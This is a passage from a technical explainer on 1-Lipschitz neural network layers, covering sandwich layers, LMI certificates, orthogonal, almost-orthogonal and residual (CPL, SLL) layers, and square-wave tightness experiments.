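Conversely, a ReLU network that satisfies the LMI can compute MaxMin on bounded inputs. With $s = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $t = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$, the maximum and minimum are $(s \pm |t|)/\sqrt2$. The three neurons $\sigma(t)$, $\sigma(-t)$ and $\sigma(s + c)$ are enough to compute them, if $c$ is large enough to keep the last one active. For $\gamma = 1$ and $\Lambda = I$, the test matrix $2I - W_0W_0^\top - W_1^\top W_1$ is zero, so the LMI holds. Chaining such networks preserves the LMI, because their inequalities add up. So if width and depth may grow, ReLU sandwich networks represent the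 same functions on bounded inputs as MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1. Whether ReLU sandwich networks can approximate every real-valued function with Lipschitz constant 1 is therefore the same question that Anil and colleagues left open for MaxMin networks.

Later evidence suggests that the answer is no. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) studied a function of one variable that rises with slope 1, falls with slope $-1$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and then rises again. They proved that MaxMin networks cannot represent it on the whole line. They also trained networks with three layers of width 40 on 1,000 points between $-3$ and $3$, and concluded that even a good approximation seems impossible there. This experiment can't rule out that a much larger network would succeed.

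### Reaching a network and finding it

Theorem 3.1 guarantees that suitable parameters exist for every network that satisfies the LMI, but not that gradient descent will find them. The training problem remains non-convex, and more expressive networks can be harder to train. Anil and colleagues report that FullSort can represent some functions more compactly than MaxMin but is often harder to train. Prach and Lampert note that higher expressiveness does not obviously lead to higher certified accuracy. They had expected it to, because networks with Lipschitz bound 1 generally seem to have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it.

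## What does one sandwich layer compute, and why is its bound tighter than a product of norms?

So far the bound $\gamma$ has been a property of the whole network, because each weight matrix depends on the parameters of two neighbouring layers. Wang and Manchester also write the network as a chain of separate layers, each with Lipschitz bound 1. This form gives a short proof of the guarantee and explains how a network can have Lipschitz bound 1 even when its weight matrices stretch some vectors by a factor much larger than 1.

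### Cutting the network inside its weight matrices

Each middle weight matrix is a product of two factors:

$$W_k = \big(\sqrt2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_k\big)\big(\sqrt2\,A_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}\big).$$

The left factor contains only parameters with index $k$, and the right factor only parameters with index $k-1$. We can therefore cut the network between the two factors instead of between whole weight matrices. Let $z_k$ be the output of the $k$-th hidden layer's neurons, and let $h_k = \sqrt2\,A_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}z_k$ be the vector that crosses the cut. (The paper prints $A_k$ and $\Psi_k$ in this definition, but the two forms of the network agree only with the index $k-1$.) The network becomes

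$$\begin{aligned}
h_0 &= \sqrt\gamma\,x,\\
h_{k+1} &= \sqrt2\,A_k^\top\Psi_k\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kh_k + b_k\big) \qquad (0 \le k \le L-1),\\
y &= \sqrt\gamma\,B_Lh_L + b_L.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line is the sandwich layer, which has its activation between two matrices. For a layer with $p$ inputs and $q$ neurons, $B$ is $q \times p$, $A$ is $q \times q$, and the output has $q$ entries.

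The network still computes the same function. Substituting the definition of $h_k$ gives $\sqrt2\,\Psi_k^{-1}B_kh_k = W_kz_k$, and in the first layer $\sqrt2\,\Psi_0^{-1}B_0\sqrt\gamma\,x = W_0x$, so every neuron receives the same input as before. The parameters $X_k$, $Y_k$, $d_k$ and $b_k$ now appear only in layer $k$, so the layers no longer share parameters and a programmer can write one layer and stack copies of it. RobustNeuralNetworks.jl's *Fitting a Curve with LBDN* builds the same network from the parameters of the whole network and again as a chain of sandwich layers.

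The bound $\gamma$ enters as two factors of $\sqrt\gamma$, one before the first layer and one in the output layer. Any other split of $\gamma$ gives the same set of networks, because multiplying every $\Psi_k$ by the same number $c$ divides $W_0$ by $c$, multiplies $W_L$ by $c$ and leaves the other weights unchanged.

In the step-by-step example for $|x|$, the sandwich layer sends $x$ to the vector $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|x|, |x|)$, which has length $|x|$. The output layer then combines the two entries into $|x|$. Neither step lengthens its input, although $W_0$ and $W_1$ both have spectral norm $\sqrt2$.

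### Why the layer has Lipschitz bound 1

Feed two inputs that differ by $\Delta h$ into a sandwich layer. The biases cancel, and each neuron multiplies its input difference by some slope between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the diagonal matrix of these slopes, the outputs differ by

$$\sqrt2A^\top\Psi J\sqrt2\Psi^{-1}B\,\Delta h = 2A^\top JB\,\Delta h.$$

The matrices $\Psi$ and $\Psi^{-1}$ cancel because diagonal matrices commute. It remains to show that $2A^\top JB$ has spectral norm at most 1, which means that $g^\top(2A^\top JB)h \le 1$ for all unit vectors $g$ and $h$. With $u = Ag$ and $w = Bh$,

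$$g^\top(2A^\top JB)h = \sum_i J_{ii}\,2u_iw_i \;\le\; \sum_i J_{ii}\,\tfrac12(u_i+w_i)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\|Ag+Bh\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\|g\|^2+\|h\|^2\big) = 1.$$

The first inequality holds because $(u_i+w_i)^2 - 4u_iw_i = (u_i-w_i)^2 \ge 0$ and $J_{ii} \ge 0$, and the second because $J_{ii} \le 1$. The third holds because the rows of $[\,A\;\;B\,]$ are orthonormal.

Negative slopes would break the first inequality, which is why the network for $|x|$ exceeded its bound when we replaced ReLU with the absolute value.

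Wang and Manchester prove the same result from the LMI. They treat the layer as a network with one hidden layer, set $\gamma = 1$ and use the multiplier $\Psi^2$. The test matrix is then $2\Psi(I - AA^\top - BB^\top)\Psi$, which is zero. Composing the layers gives a second proof of the bound for the whole network. The $L$ sandwich layers never increase the distance between two inputs, and the two ends of the network each multiply that distance by at most $\sqrt\gamma$, because $\|B_L\| \le 1$.

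The factors of $\sqrt2$ are easy to omit. Brau and colleagues list the layer as $A^\top\sigma(Bx+b)$, without $\Psi$ or either $\sqrt2$. A layer coded this way still has Lipschitz bound 1, but it at least halves the distance between any two inputs. Eight such layers would shrink distances by a factor of at least 256, making the network almost constant.

### What Ψ, A and B do

The matrix $\Psi$ rescales each neuron's input and output. If $\psi$ is a neuron's entry in $\Psi$, the neuron computes $\psi\,\sigma(v/\psi + b)$ from its input $v$. Its slope is the slope of $\sigma$ at $v/\psi + b$, so it stays between 0 and 1 for any positive $\psi$. With the hyperbolic tangent and no bias, the output levels off at $\pm\psi$, and the steepest slope is always 1. For $\psi = 0.1$ the curve is a small, abrupt step, and for $\psi = 10$ it is almost a straight line for inputs between $-1$ and 1.

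Wang and Manchester therefore describe $\Psi$ as a way for the optimizer to search over a rich set of activations. This does not apply to ReLU, because the bias can absorb $\Psi$, as we saw in the previous section. Wang and Manchester used ReLU by default in their experiments, so $\Psi$ could have affected training, but not which functions the layers could compute.

The matrix $B$ determines what each neuron responds to, and $A^\top$ determines where its output goes. Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $A$ and $B$. These rows satisfy $\|A_i\|^2 + \|B_i\|^2 = 1$, so a longer $B_i$ means a shorter $A_i$. When neuron $i$ is on, it contributes the matrix $2A_i^\top B_i$ to the layer's Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives). This contribution has norm $2\|A_i\|\|B_i\|$, which is 1 if both rows have length $1/\sqrt2$, 0.96 if their lengths are 0.8 and 0.6, and about 0.2 if their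 lengths are 0.995 and 0.1.

Rows of different neurons must also be perpendicular, which means

$$A_i\cdot A_j + B_i\cdot B_j = 0.$$

If two neurons respond to similar directions, $B_i\cdot B_j$ is positive, so $A_i\cdot A_j$ must be negative and their outputs partly cancel. If they respond to opposite directions, their outputs may reinforce each other, as in the layer for $|x|$. Its two neurons receive $x$ and $-x$, so only one is on at a time, and both can send their output in the same direction.

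Choosing $A = B = I/\sqrt2$ and $\Psi = I$ satisfies $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$ and turns the layer into

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,h_{\text{in}} + b\big) = \sigma(h_{\text{in}} + b),$$

a plain activation with a bias. The Cayley transform produces these matrices from $X = 0$ and $Y = -(\sqrt2-1)I \approx -0.414\,I$. If we keep $A$ and set $B = Q/\sqrt2$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, the layer computes $\sigma(Qh_{\text{in}} + b)$. An orthogonal layer followed by an activation is therefore a sandwich layer in which every neuron's incoming and outgoing rows have equal length.

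### Weight matrices with norms above 1

Near a given input, the network acts like its Jacobian. We can write this matrix in two ways:

$$W_LJ_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots J_0W_0 \;=\; \gamma\,B_L\,\big(2A_{L-1}^\top J_{L-1}B_{L-1}\big)\cdots\big(2A_0^\top J_0B_0\big).$$

Both sides give a bound that is a product of norms, but they group the factors differently. On the left, each $J_k$ stands alone, and its norm can be 1. The product of the norms is exact only if every activation perfectly aligns the directions that neighbouring weight matrices stretch most. On the right, each $J_k$ is grouped with the matrices on either side of it, so the bound depends on the angle between these directions.

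Let $w$ be a unit vector in the space of a layer's neurons, pointing along the differences that the incoming weights produce most strongly. Let $u$ be the unit vector to which the outgoing weights respond most strongly. The activation passes on the fraction $u^\top Jw$. The entries of $J - \tfrac12I$ lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so

$$u^\top Jw = \tfrac12u^\top w + u^\top\big(J - \tfrac12I\big)w \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(1 + u^\top w\big).$$

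All of the signal can pass when $u$ and $w$ are the same, but at most half can when they are perpendicular. In the network for $|x|$, the incoming weights point along $(1,-1)$ and the outgoing weights along $(1,1)$, which are perpendicular. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the largest possible slope is $\sqrt2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt2 = 1$.

The gap between the two bounds can double with every layer. Applying the absolute value again and again still gives $|x|$, and a network with $L$ hidden layers can do this with

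$$W_0 = \begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_k = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_L = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each middle matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is $2^L$, or 256 for eight hidden layers, even though the network is a chain of sandwich layers with $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma = 1$ and every $\Psi_k$ is the identity, $2^L$ is the largest possible product bound, because $A_k$ and $B_k$ have norm at most 1. With other choices of $\Psi_k$, the product bound has no upper limit.

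Wang and Manchester express the same point as a set of weighted norm bounds. They prove that the weights of every sandwich network satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
\big\|\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,B_0^+\Psi_0W_0\big\| &\le \sqrt\gamma,\\
\big\|\tfrac12\,B_k^+\Psi_kW_k\Psi_{k-1}^{-1}(A_{k-1}^\top)^+\big\| &\le 1 \qquad (1 \le k \le L-1),\\
\big\|\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,W_L\Psi_{L-1}^{-1}(A_{L-1}^\top)^+\big\| &\le \sqrt\gamma,
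\end{aligned}$$

where $^+$ marks the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. The proposition in Wang and Manchester prints $B_k^\top$ in the middle line, but the proof uses $B_k^+$, and only the pseudoinverse lets the weighted matrices multiply back to the full Jacobian.

Inserting the formula for $W_k$ shows why the middle bound holds. The matrix inside the norm becomes $B_k^+B_k\,A_{k-1}^\top(A_{k-1}^\top)^+$, a product of two orthogonal projections, so its norm is at most 1. The weighting has removed the scale that $A$, $B$ and $\Psi$ gave to $W_k$. The guarantee then depends on the layers' own matrices $2A_k^\top J_kB_k$, which appear between the weighted matrices in the Jacobian and have norm at most 1. For the $|x|$ network, both weighted norms are 1, while the plain spectral norms are $\sqrt2$.

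### Fitting a square wave

Wang and Manchester fitted networks to a square wave to test how much of the permitted slope trained networks use. The target equals 1 on $[-2,-1)$ and $[0,1)$ and 0 elsewhere on $[-2,2]$, so it jumps at $-1$, 0 and 1. No function with a Lipschitz bound can follow a jump exactly, so training favours steep slopes near the jumps. A network whose slopes stay well below the imposed bound $\gamma$ fits the data worse than the bound allows.

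Besides sandwich and orthogonal layers, they tested almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which rescale a weight matrix so that its norm is at most 1, and SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which are residual. Every network had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. Sandwich layers need more parameters per neuron, so the sandwich network had 86 neurons per layer and the others had 128. The training set had 300 points drawn uniformly from the interval.

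After training, a gradient search looked for the two inputs with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. The ratio it found is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Tightness is that lower bound as a percentage of $\gamma$.

| Layer | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 5$ | $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 99.9 | 99.3 | 94.0 |
| SLL | 99.9 | 90.5 | 67.9 |
| Orthogonal | 74.1 | 72.8 | 64.5 |
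| AOL | 77.2 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

With $\gamma = 10$, the steepest slope found was 9.4 in the sandwich network and about 4.8 in the AOL network. At those slopes, a rise from 0 to 1 takes a distance of about 0.11 and 0.21, respectively.

The loss of slope in the orthogonal and AOL networks came from composing the layers. When Wang and Manchester measured each layer separately at $\gamma = 1$, every sandwich, orthogonal and AOL layer reached at least 99.1% of its own bound, but the complete orthogonal network reached only 74.1%. In the sandwich network, the product of the nine weight matrices' spectral norms was 65.9, an average factor of about 1.6 per matrix. The product bound would therefore have been 65.9, although the network's slope can never exceed 1.

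A smaller example from the same research group, in RobustNeuralNetworks.jl, gave a similar result. It fits a network with $\gamma = 10$ and four hidden layers of 16 neurons to a single step on the interval from $-0.3$ to 0.3. The steepest slope between neighbouring grid points was 9.04 after 100 passes through the data, and 9.94 after 300. The final mean squared error was 0.0148, compared with 0.0139 on the same 61 points for a straight ramp of slope 10 through the middle of the step, which the documentation plots as the best possible fit.

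The steepness of a function with only one input is easy to check, so the high values for sandwich networks are convincing. They show that gradient descent can find networks that use nearly all of the permitted slope, which the completeness theorem does not guarantee. The comparison between layer types is less certain, because Wang and Manchester give one value per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. The default activation was also ReLU, which puts orthogonal layers at a disadvantage on a curve that rises and falls. Anil and colleagues designed GroupSort to avoid the loss of slope that ReLU causes, so an orthogonal network using it might have come closer to its bound.

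The three jumps also affect the training loss less as $\gamma$ grows. At slope 1, each full rise or fall takes a distance of 1, so the three cover three quarters of the interval. At slope 10 they cover 7.5% of it, or about 22 of the 300 training points. Making the network steeper therefore reduces the loss by less, which may be one reason even the sandwich network dropped to 94.0% at $\gamma = 10$.

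A low tightness value would be harder to interpret for an image classifier, because a gradient search over thousands of inputs can miss the steepest region. High tightness would not guarantee large certified radii, because it describes only the steepest place in the whole input space. Around the test images, the gap between the top two scores may shrink much more slowly than the global bound allows.

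## How do sandwich layers differ from SDP training, orthogonal layers and residual layers?

The orthogonal, almost-orthogonal and residual layers from the square-wave experiment all have Lipschitz bound 1, but they enforce it with different formulas and exclude different networks. An older approach trains ordinary layers and uses a solver or a penalty to make their weights satisfy the LMI.

### Keeping ordinary weights inside the LMI

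Take again the network with a single hidden neuron, $y = w_1\sigma(w_0x)$, and set $\gamma = 1$. If we treat $\hat w_0 = \lambda w_0$ as the unknown, the LMI becomes

$$2\lambda \ge \hat w_0^2 + w_1^2.$$

The points $(\hat w_0, w_1, \lambda)$ that satisfy this condition form a convex set shaped like a filled bowl, but a gradient step can still leave it. For example, the point $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ lies on the bowl's surface. Raising $w_1$ to 0.6 increases the right-hand side to 0.61 while the left-hand side stays at 0.5, so the condition fails.

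A projection method takes a training step even if it leaves the allowed region, then moves to the nearest allowed point. Finding that point is a short calculation for one neuron, but for a whole network it requires solving a new semidefinite program after each update.

A barrier method adds $-\rho\log\det H$ to the loss, with a small positive $\rho$. In the example, $\det H = 2\lambda - \hat w_0^2 - w_1^2$, so the penalty grows without limit near the surface where $\det H = 0$. Its gradient contains $H^{-1}$, where $H$ has one row for every neuron, input and output. The optimizer must also shorten any step that would cross the surface. Networks whose $H$ is singular, such as the one for $|x|$ with $\gamma = 1$, lie on the surface, so a barrier method can approach but never reach them.

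Inverting a dense matrix takes work that grows with the cube of its size, so twice as many neurons need about eight times the work. Wang and Manchester attribute the projection method to Pauli and colleagues and the barrier method to Revay and colleagues, and give no timings for the bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, blame the bottleneck on the restrictions of existing SDP solvers. The limit may therefore rise, because $H$ is mostly zeros and a program can eliminate one layer at a time. The work in a barrier step would then depend on the width of each layer instead of the total number of neurons.

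SDP training searches the same set of networks as the sandwich parameterization, except for the surface that a barrier excludes, but it is slower.

### Computing a bound after training

Another option is to train without the LMI and solve the semidefinite program for the finished weights. Several methods split it into smaller pieces. Wang and Manchester cite Xue and colleagues, who broke the large semidefinite program into many small ones in 2022. Compositional methods, including that of Xu and Sivaranjani, go through the network one layer at a time. Eliminating the layers in order gives the recursion

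$$M_0 = \gamma I,\qquad M_{k+1} = 2\Lambda_k - \Lambda_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k,$$

and the LMI holds if every $M_k$ is positive definite and $\gamma I - W_LM_L^{-1}W_L^\top \succeq 0$. Each matrix is only as large as one layer, so the work grows in proportion to the depth.

Fixing each $\Lambda_k$ before the later weights enter the calculation can loosen the bound. A simple rule sets $\Lambda_k = \lambda_kI$ with $\lambda_k = 1/\|W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\|$, which maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of $M_{k+1}$ and needs no solver. For the network $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$, this rule gives $\lambda_0 = \gamma/2$ and a bound of $\sqrt2$, between the LMI bound of 1 and the product bound of 2.

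A better bound does not make a network less sensitive. Brau and colleagues point out that large certificates require training that pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Bounds that hold only near one input can also be slow to use. Araujo and colleagues report that certifying the TinyImageNet validation set took 41 minutes with a local method, compared with 8 seconds for a network with a built-in bound.

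### Limiting each weight matrix separately

The simplest built-in bound is spectral normalisation, which divides a free matrix $V$ by its spectral norm:

$$W = V/\|V\|.$$

Dividing $V$ by its spectral norm can produce every matrix $W$ with spectral norm exactly 1. The division scales all directions equally, so if $V$ has singular values 10, 1 and 1, then $W$ has 1, 0.1 and 0.1. A gradient component scaled by 0.1 in each of ten layers shrinks by a factor of ten billion.

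Orthogonal layers avoid this by setting every singular value to 1. With the skew-symmetric matrix $K = V - V^\top$, the common formulas are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Cayley:}\quad & W = (I-K)(I+K)^{-1},\\
\text{matrix exponential:}\quad & W = I + K + \tfrac12K^2 + \tfrac16K^3 + \cdots,\\
\text{inverse square root:}\quad & W = V(V^\top V)^{-1/2}.
\end{aligned}$$

The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential produce only orthogonal matrices with determinant 1, so neither can produce the reflection $\mathrm{diag}(1,-1)$. The inverse square root can produce every orthogonal matrix but needs an invertible $V$.

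A program can also make weights close to orthogonal without such a formula. Brau and colleagues describe Parseval networks, which add the penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ to the loss. With $\beta$ and the learning rate both at $\tfrac12$, a gradient step on the penalty alone changes each singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. During training the penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights end up close to orthogonal, but exact orthogonality isn't guaranteed. Manifold optimisation guarantees it by starting from an orthogonal matrix, removing the part of the gradient that would leave the orthogonal set, and then moving along that set. Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolution kernels.

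Orthogonal layers are meant to keep gradients from shrinking in deep networks. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by $W^\top$ at each layer, which preserves the gradient's length if $W$ is orthogonal. If each layer instead shortened the gradient by 10%, 12% of its length would remain after 20 layers. Networks that shrink distances also have small gaps between their class scores, and therefore small certified radii.

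A square orthogonal layer can't dampen a noisy direction or drop a useless one. For example, it can't represent $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ or $\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac12)$, although both have norm 1. A sandwich layer with the identity as its activation can represent every matrix with norm at most 1 (Proposition 3.3). However, an orthogonal layer works with any activation that has Lipschitz constant 1, including GroupSort. The proof for sandwich layers doesn't cover GroupSort, because it requires an activation that acts on each neuron separately with slopes between 0 and 1.

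### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert introduced almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) in 2022. Their formula replaces the matrix inverse with a sum over rows:

$$W = VT^{-1/2},\qquad T_{ii} = \sum_j\big|V^\top V\big|_{ij}.$$

Araujo and colleagues show that a diagonal matrix $T$ with $T - V^\top V \succeq 0$ is all that a layer of the form $VT^{-1/2}$ needs for norm at most 1. Taking $T = \|V\|^2I$ gives spectral normalisation, and $V^\top V = T = I$ gives orthogonal layers. To check the AOL choice, write $M = V^\top V$. For any vector $u$,

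$$u^\top(T-M)u \;\ge\; \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}|M_{ij}|\,\big(|u_i|-|u_j|\big)^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular, AOL's formula only rescales them to length 1, so $W$ has orthonormal columns. Otherwise it shrinks each column according to its overlap with the others. AOL can't produce some matrices that spectral normalisation can, such as $\mathrm{diag}(1,\tfrac12)$. The columns of this matrix are perpendicular, but the columns of $W$ are perpendicular only if those of $V$ are, and then both must have length 1.

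AOL layers are called "almost orthogonal" because their trained weights end up close to orthogonal. Araujo and colleagues explain that the AOL choice of $T$ brings $W^\top W$ closest to the identity among all diagonal matrices $T$ for which each diagonal entry of $T - V^\top V$ is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Searching over all $T$ with $T - V^\top V \succeq 0$ could bring it closer still, but would require solving a convex program for every layer, which they consider impractical at scale.

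### Residual layers that contain their activation

The addition in a residual layer is called a skip connection, and it normally adds the two Lipschitz constants as well. If the nonlinear part has constant 1, the sum can have constant 2. Convex potential layers (CPL) avoid this by subtracting:

$$h(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W\sigma(W^\top x + b).$$

Because $\sigma$ is increasing, $W\sigma(W^\top x+b)$ is the gradient of a convex function. A gradient descent step on this function never increases the distance between two points if the step size is at most $2/\|W\|^2$, the largest value that guarantees this.

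Araujo and colleagues generalise this to $h(x) = x - 2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x + b)$ for any positive diagonal $T$ with $W^\top W \preceq T$. The proof uses the inequality behind the LMI with $T^{-1}$ as the multiplier. With $\Delta v = W^\top\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ as the difference after the activation,

$$\|\Delta h\|^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2 - 4\Delta z^\top T^{-1}\Delta v + 4\Delta z^\top T^{-1}W^\top WT^{-1}\Delta z \;\le\; \|\Delta x\|^2 - 4\Delta z^\top T^{-1}(\Delta v - \Delta z) \;\le\; \|\Delta x\|^2.$$

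SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) use a weighted version of the AOL sum, with a trainable positive number $q_i$ for each neuron:

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j\big|W^\top W\big|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

Araujo and colleagues expected the numbers $q_i$ to make the layers more expressive. With ReLU, which their experiments used, the $q_i$ don't let the layers represent any new functions, because multiplying the $i$-th column of $W$ and the $i$-th bias by $q_i$ and dropping the $q_i$ from the sum gives exactly the same layer. They can still change the course of training, as $\Psi$ can in a ReLU sandwich layer.

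SLL doesn't contain every CPL layer either. If the columns of $W$ are three unit vectors at 120° to one another, then $\|W\|^2 = 1.5$, so CPL can use $T = 1.5I$. In the SLL formula, the neuron with the smallest $q_i$ always has $T_{ii} \ge 2$, so the SLL layer subtracts less for that neuron than the constraint allows. However, SLL computes $T$ with only a sum, whereas CPL needs a spectral norm.

### One inequality, two solutions

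Both residual and sandwich layers are special cases of

$$h(x) = Hx + G\,\sigma(W^\top x + b).$$

Araujo and colleagues prove that this layer has Lipschitz bound 1 if some non-negative diagonal $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -W\Lambda\\ -\Lambda W^\top & 2\Lambda\end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix}H^\top\\ G^\top\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}H & G\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The inequality is the single-layer LMI with an extra matrix $H$ for the skip connection. Its quadratic form is $\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|H\Delta x + G\Delta z\|^2 - 2\Delta z^\top\Lambda(W^\top\Delta x - \Delta z)$, where the last term accounts for the activation as before.

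Setting $H = I$ makes the upper-left block of the difference zero. If a diagonal block of a positive semidefinite matrix is zero, the off-diagonal blocks beside it must also be zero, so $G = -W\Lambda$. With $T = 2\Lambda^{-1}$ this becomes $G = -2WT^{-1}$, and the inequality reduces to $W^\top W \preceq T$. A full skip connection with bound 1 therefore forces each neuron's outgoing weights to point opposite to its incoming weights, so training can choose only the length of the outgoing weights.

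Setting $H = 0$ leaves the outgoing weights free, and the inequality reduces to the test for one hidden layer with $\gamma = 1$:

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W^\top W\Lambda - G^\top G \succeq 0,$$

and the sandwich layer solves it with $\Lambda = \Psi^2$, $W^\top = \sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B$ and $G = \sqrt2A^\top\Psi$. The incoming and outgoing weights can point in unrelated directions, and the layer can have different numbers of inputs and outputs, whereas $x$ and the term subtracted from it must have the same size.

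### What the skip connection buys

With one input and one ReLU neuron, the output slope is $H$ when the neuron is off and $H + GW$ when it is on. Both must lie between $-1$ and $1$. For $H = 1$, the neuron can change the slope by up to 2, as in $x - 2\sigma(x) = -|x|$, where the slope goes from 1 to $-1$. For $H = 0$, as in a feedforward network, the change is at most 1, and representing $-|x|$ takes two neurons.

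The difference matters more in wide layers. A ReLU sandwich layer has the Jacobian $2A^\top JB$, whose rank is at most the number of neurons that are on. If 40 of 100 neurons are on, at least 60 of 100 input directions have no effect on the output. A residual layer with all its neurons off passes every direction through unchanged. If $W$ has orthonormal columns and $T = I$, the residual layer's Jacobian is $I - 2WJW^\top$, which is orthogonal for every pattern of on and off neurons, so the layer never shortens a gradient. Brau and colleagues cite experiments by Prach and colleagues in which the residual term improved performance.

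What sandwich layers lose without the skip connection is economy. For ReLU on bounded inputs, they can still compute any residual layer of this type. Let the residual layer have $d$ inputs and $m$ neurons. The matrix $S = WT^{-1/2}$ has norm at most 1, so placing $(I - S^\top S)^{1/2}$ below it gives a matrix $U$ with orthonormal columns. If $\tilde x$ is $x$ followed by $m$ zeros and $c = T^{-1/2}b$, the layer's output is the first $d$ entries of

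$$\tilde x - 2U\sigma(U^\top\tilde x + c).$$

In coordinates whose first $m$ axes are the columns of $U$, this map replaces each of the first $m$ entries $v_i$ with $-|v_i + c_i| - c_i$ and leaves the other $d$ unchanged. Two neurons compute each absolute value, and one neuron that is always on passes each remaining entry through. A hidden layer with $2m + d$ neurons that satisfies the LMI can therefore replace a residual layer with $m$ neurons. Araujo and colleagues say only that the expressive power of residual and non-residual networks is difficult to compare in general, and this remains true for networks of equal size.

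### A residual layer that scaled SLL cannot reach

Sandwich networks reach any bound $\gamma$ by multiplying the input and the output by $\sqrt\gamma$. Wang and Manchester show that the same trick falls short for SLL. A scaled SLL layer has the form $\gamma^p h(\gamma^q x)$ with $p + q = 1$, and they compare it with the layer

$$h(x) = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 + \sigma(b_1)\\ x_2 + 0.001\,\sigma(x_2 + b_2)\end{bmatrix}.$$

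Here $H = I$, $W = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ and $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.001)$. The first neuron receives no input, so it only adds a constant. The second neuron raises the slope in the second coordinate from 1 to 1.001, so the layer has Lipschitz constant 1.001.

To check the layer against the LMI for a general $\gamma$, replace the block $I$ with $\gamma^2I$ and leave the rest as it is. The two coordinates then separate into two $2\times2$ matrices. The first gives

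$$(\gamma^2-1)(2\lambda_1-1) \ge 1,$$

which holds for $\lambda_1 \ge 250.4$ when $\gamma = 1.001$. The second gives

$$(\gamma^2-1)(2\lambda_2 - 10^{-6}) \ge (\lambda_2 + 0.001)^2,$$

which holds only at $\lambda_2 = \gamma^2 - \gamma = 0.001001$, where the two sides are equal. The LMI therefore certifies the layer with no slack. Wang and Manchester print the blocks $\gamma I - H^\top H$ and $2\Lambda - \tfrac1\gamma G^\top G$ instead. That version is correct for $H = 0$, but no $\lambda_2$ satisfies it in this example. Their multipliers do satisfy the corrected version.

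No scaled SLL layer has these weights. In SLL, each column of $G$ is a negative multiple of the matching column of $W$, but here the first column of $W$ is zero and the first column of $G$ is not. The second neuron doesn't fit the SLL form either, because it adds to the slope and an SLL neuron can only subtract from it. Scaling turns the skip connection into $1.001x$, so the neurons would have to bring the slope in the first coordinate back to exactly 1 for all inputs. If $T$ could be any diagonal matrix with $W^\top W \preceq T$, three ReLU neurons would be enough: two with opposite inputs for the first coordinate, and one for the bend in the second.

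SLL's row sums rule this out for any number of ReLU neurons. Far from the origin, for almost every pair of opposite directions, each neuron is on in exactly one of the two. Summed over both directions and both coordinates, the neurons therefore lower the slopes by at least 2, whereas this layer allows a total reduction of only 0.003. The bound of 2 follows from $T_{ii} \le \|w_i\|\sum_j\|w_j\|$, where $w_i$ are the columns of $W$ and all $q_i$ are 1. Setting every $q_i$ to 1 loses no functions with ReLU.

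### Factoring a deep residual block

CPL and SLL have one activation beside each skip connection. In common residual networks, the connection passes over several layers. Juston and colleagues treat such a block as a whole:

$$x_{\text{out}} = Ax + Bw_n,\qquad w_j = \sigma(C_jw_{j-1} + b_j),\qquad w_0 = x.$$

The matrix $A$ acts on the skip connection, and the $C_j$ are the weights inside the block. To give the block the bound $\mathcal L$, they eliminate the layers in order. With every multiplier equal to the identity, the blocks of the diagonal factor are

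$$D_1 = \mathcal L^2I - A^\top A,\qquad D_{j+1} = 2I - C_jD_j^{-1}C_j^\top \quad (1 \le j < n),$$

followed by a last block that contains $B$. All of them must be positive definite.

The Cayley route builds each layer's factors independently of the other layers. Juston and colleagues use a free matrix $V_j$ for each layer and compute

$$C_j = \sqrt2\,V_j(\alpha I + V_j^\top V_j)^{-1/2}D_j^{1/2}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

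The normalisation changes a singular value $s$ of $V_j$ to $s/\sqrt{\alpha + s^2}$, which is always below 1. This makes $D_{j+1}$ positive definite, and the calculation continues with the next layer. Cholesky factors can replace the symmetric square roots, and Juston and colleagues prove that this substitution excludes no networks.

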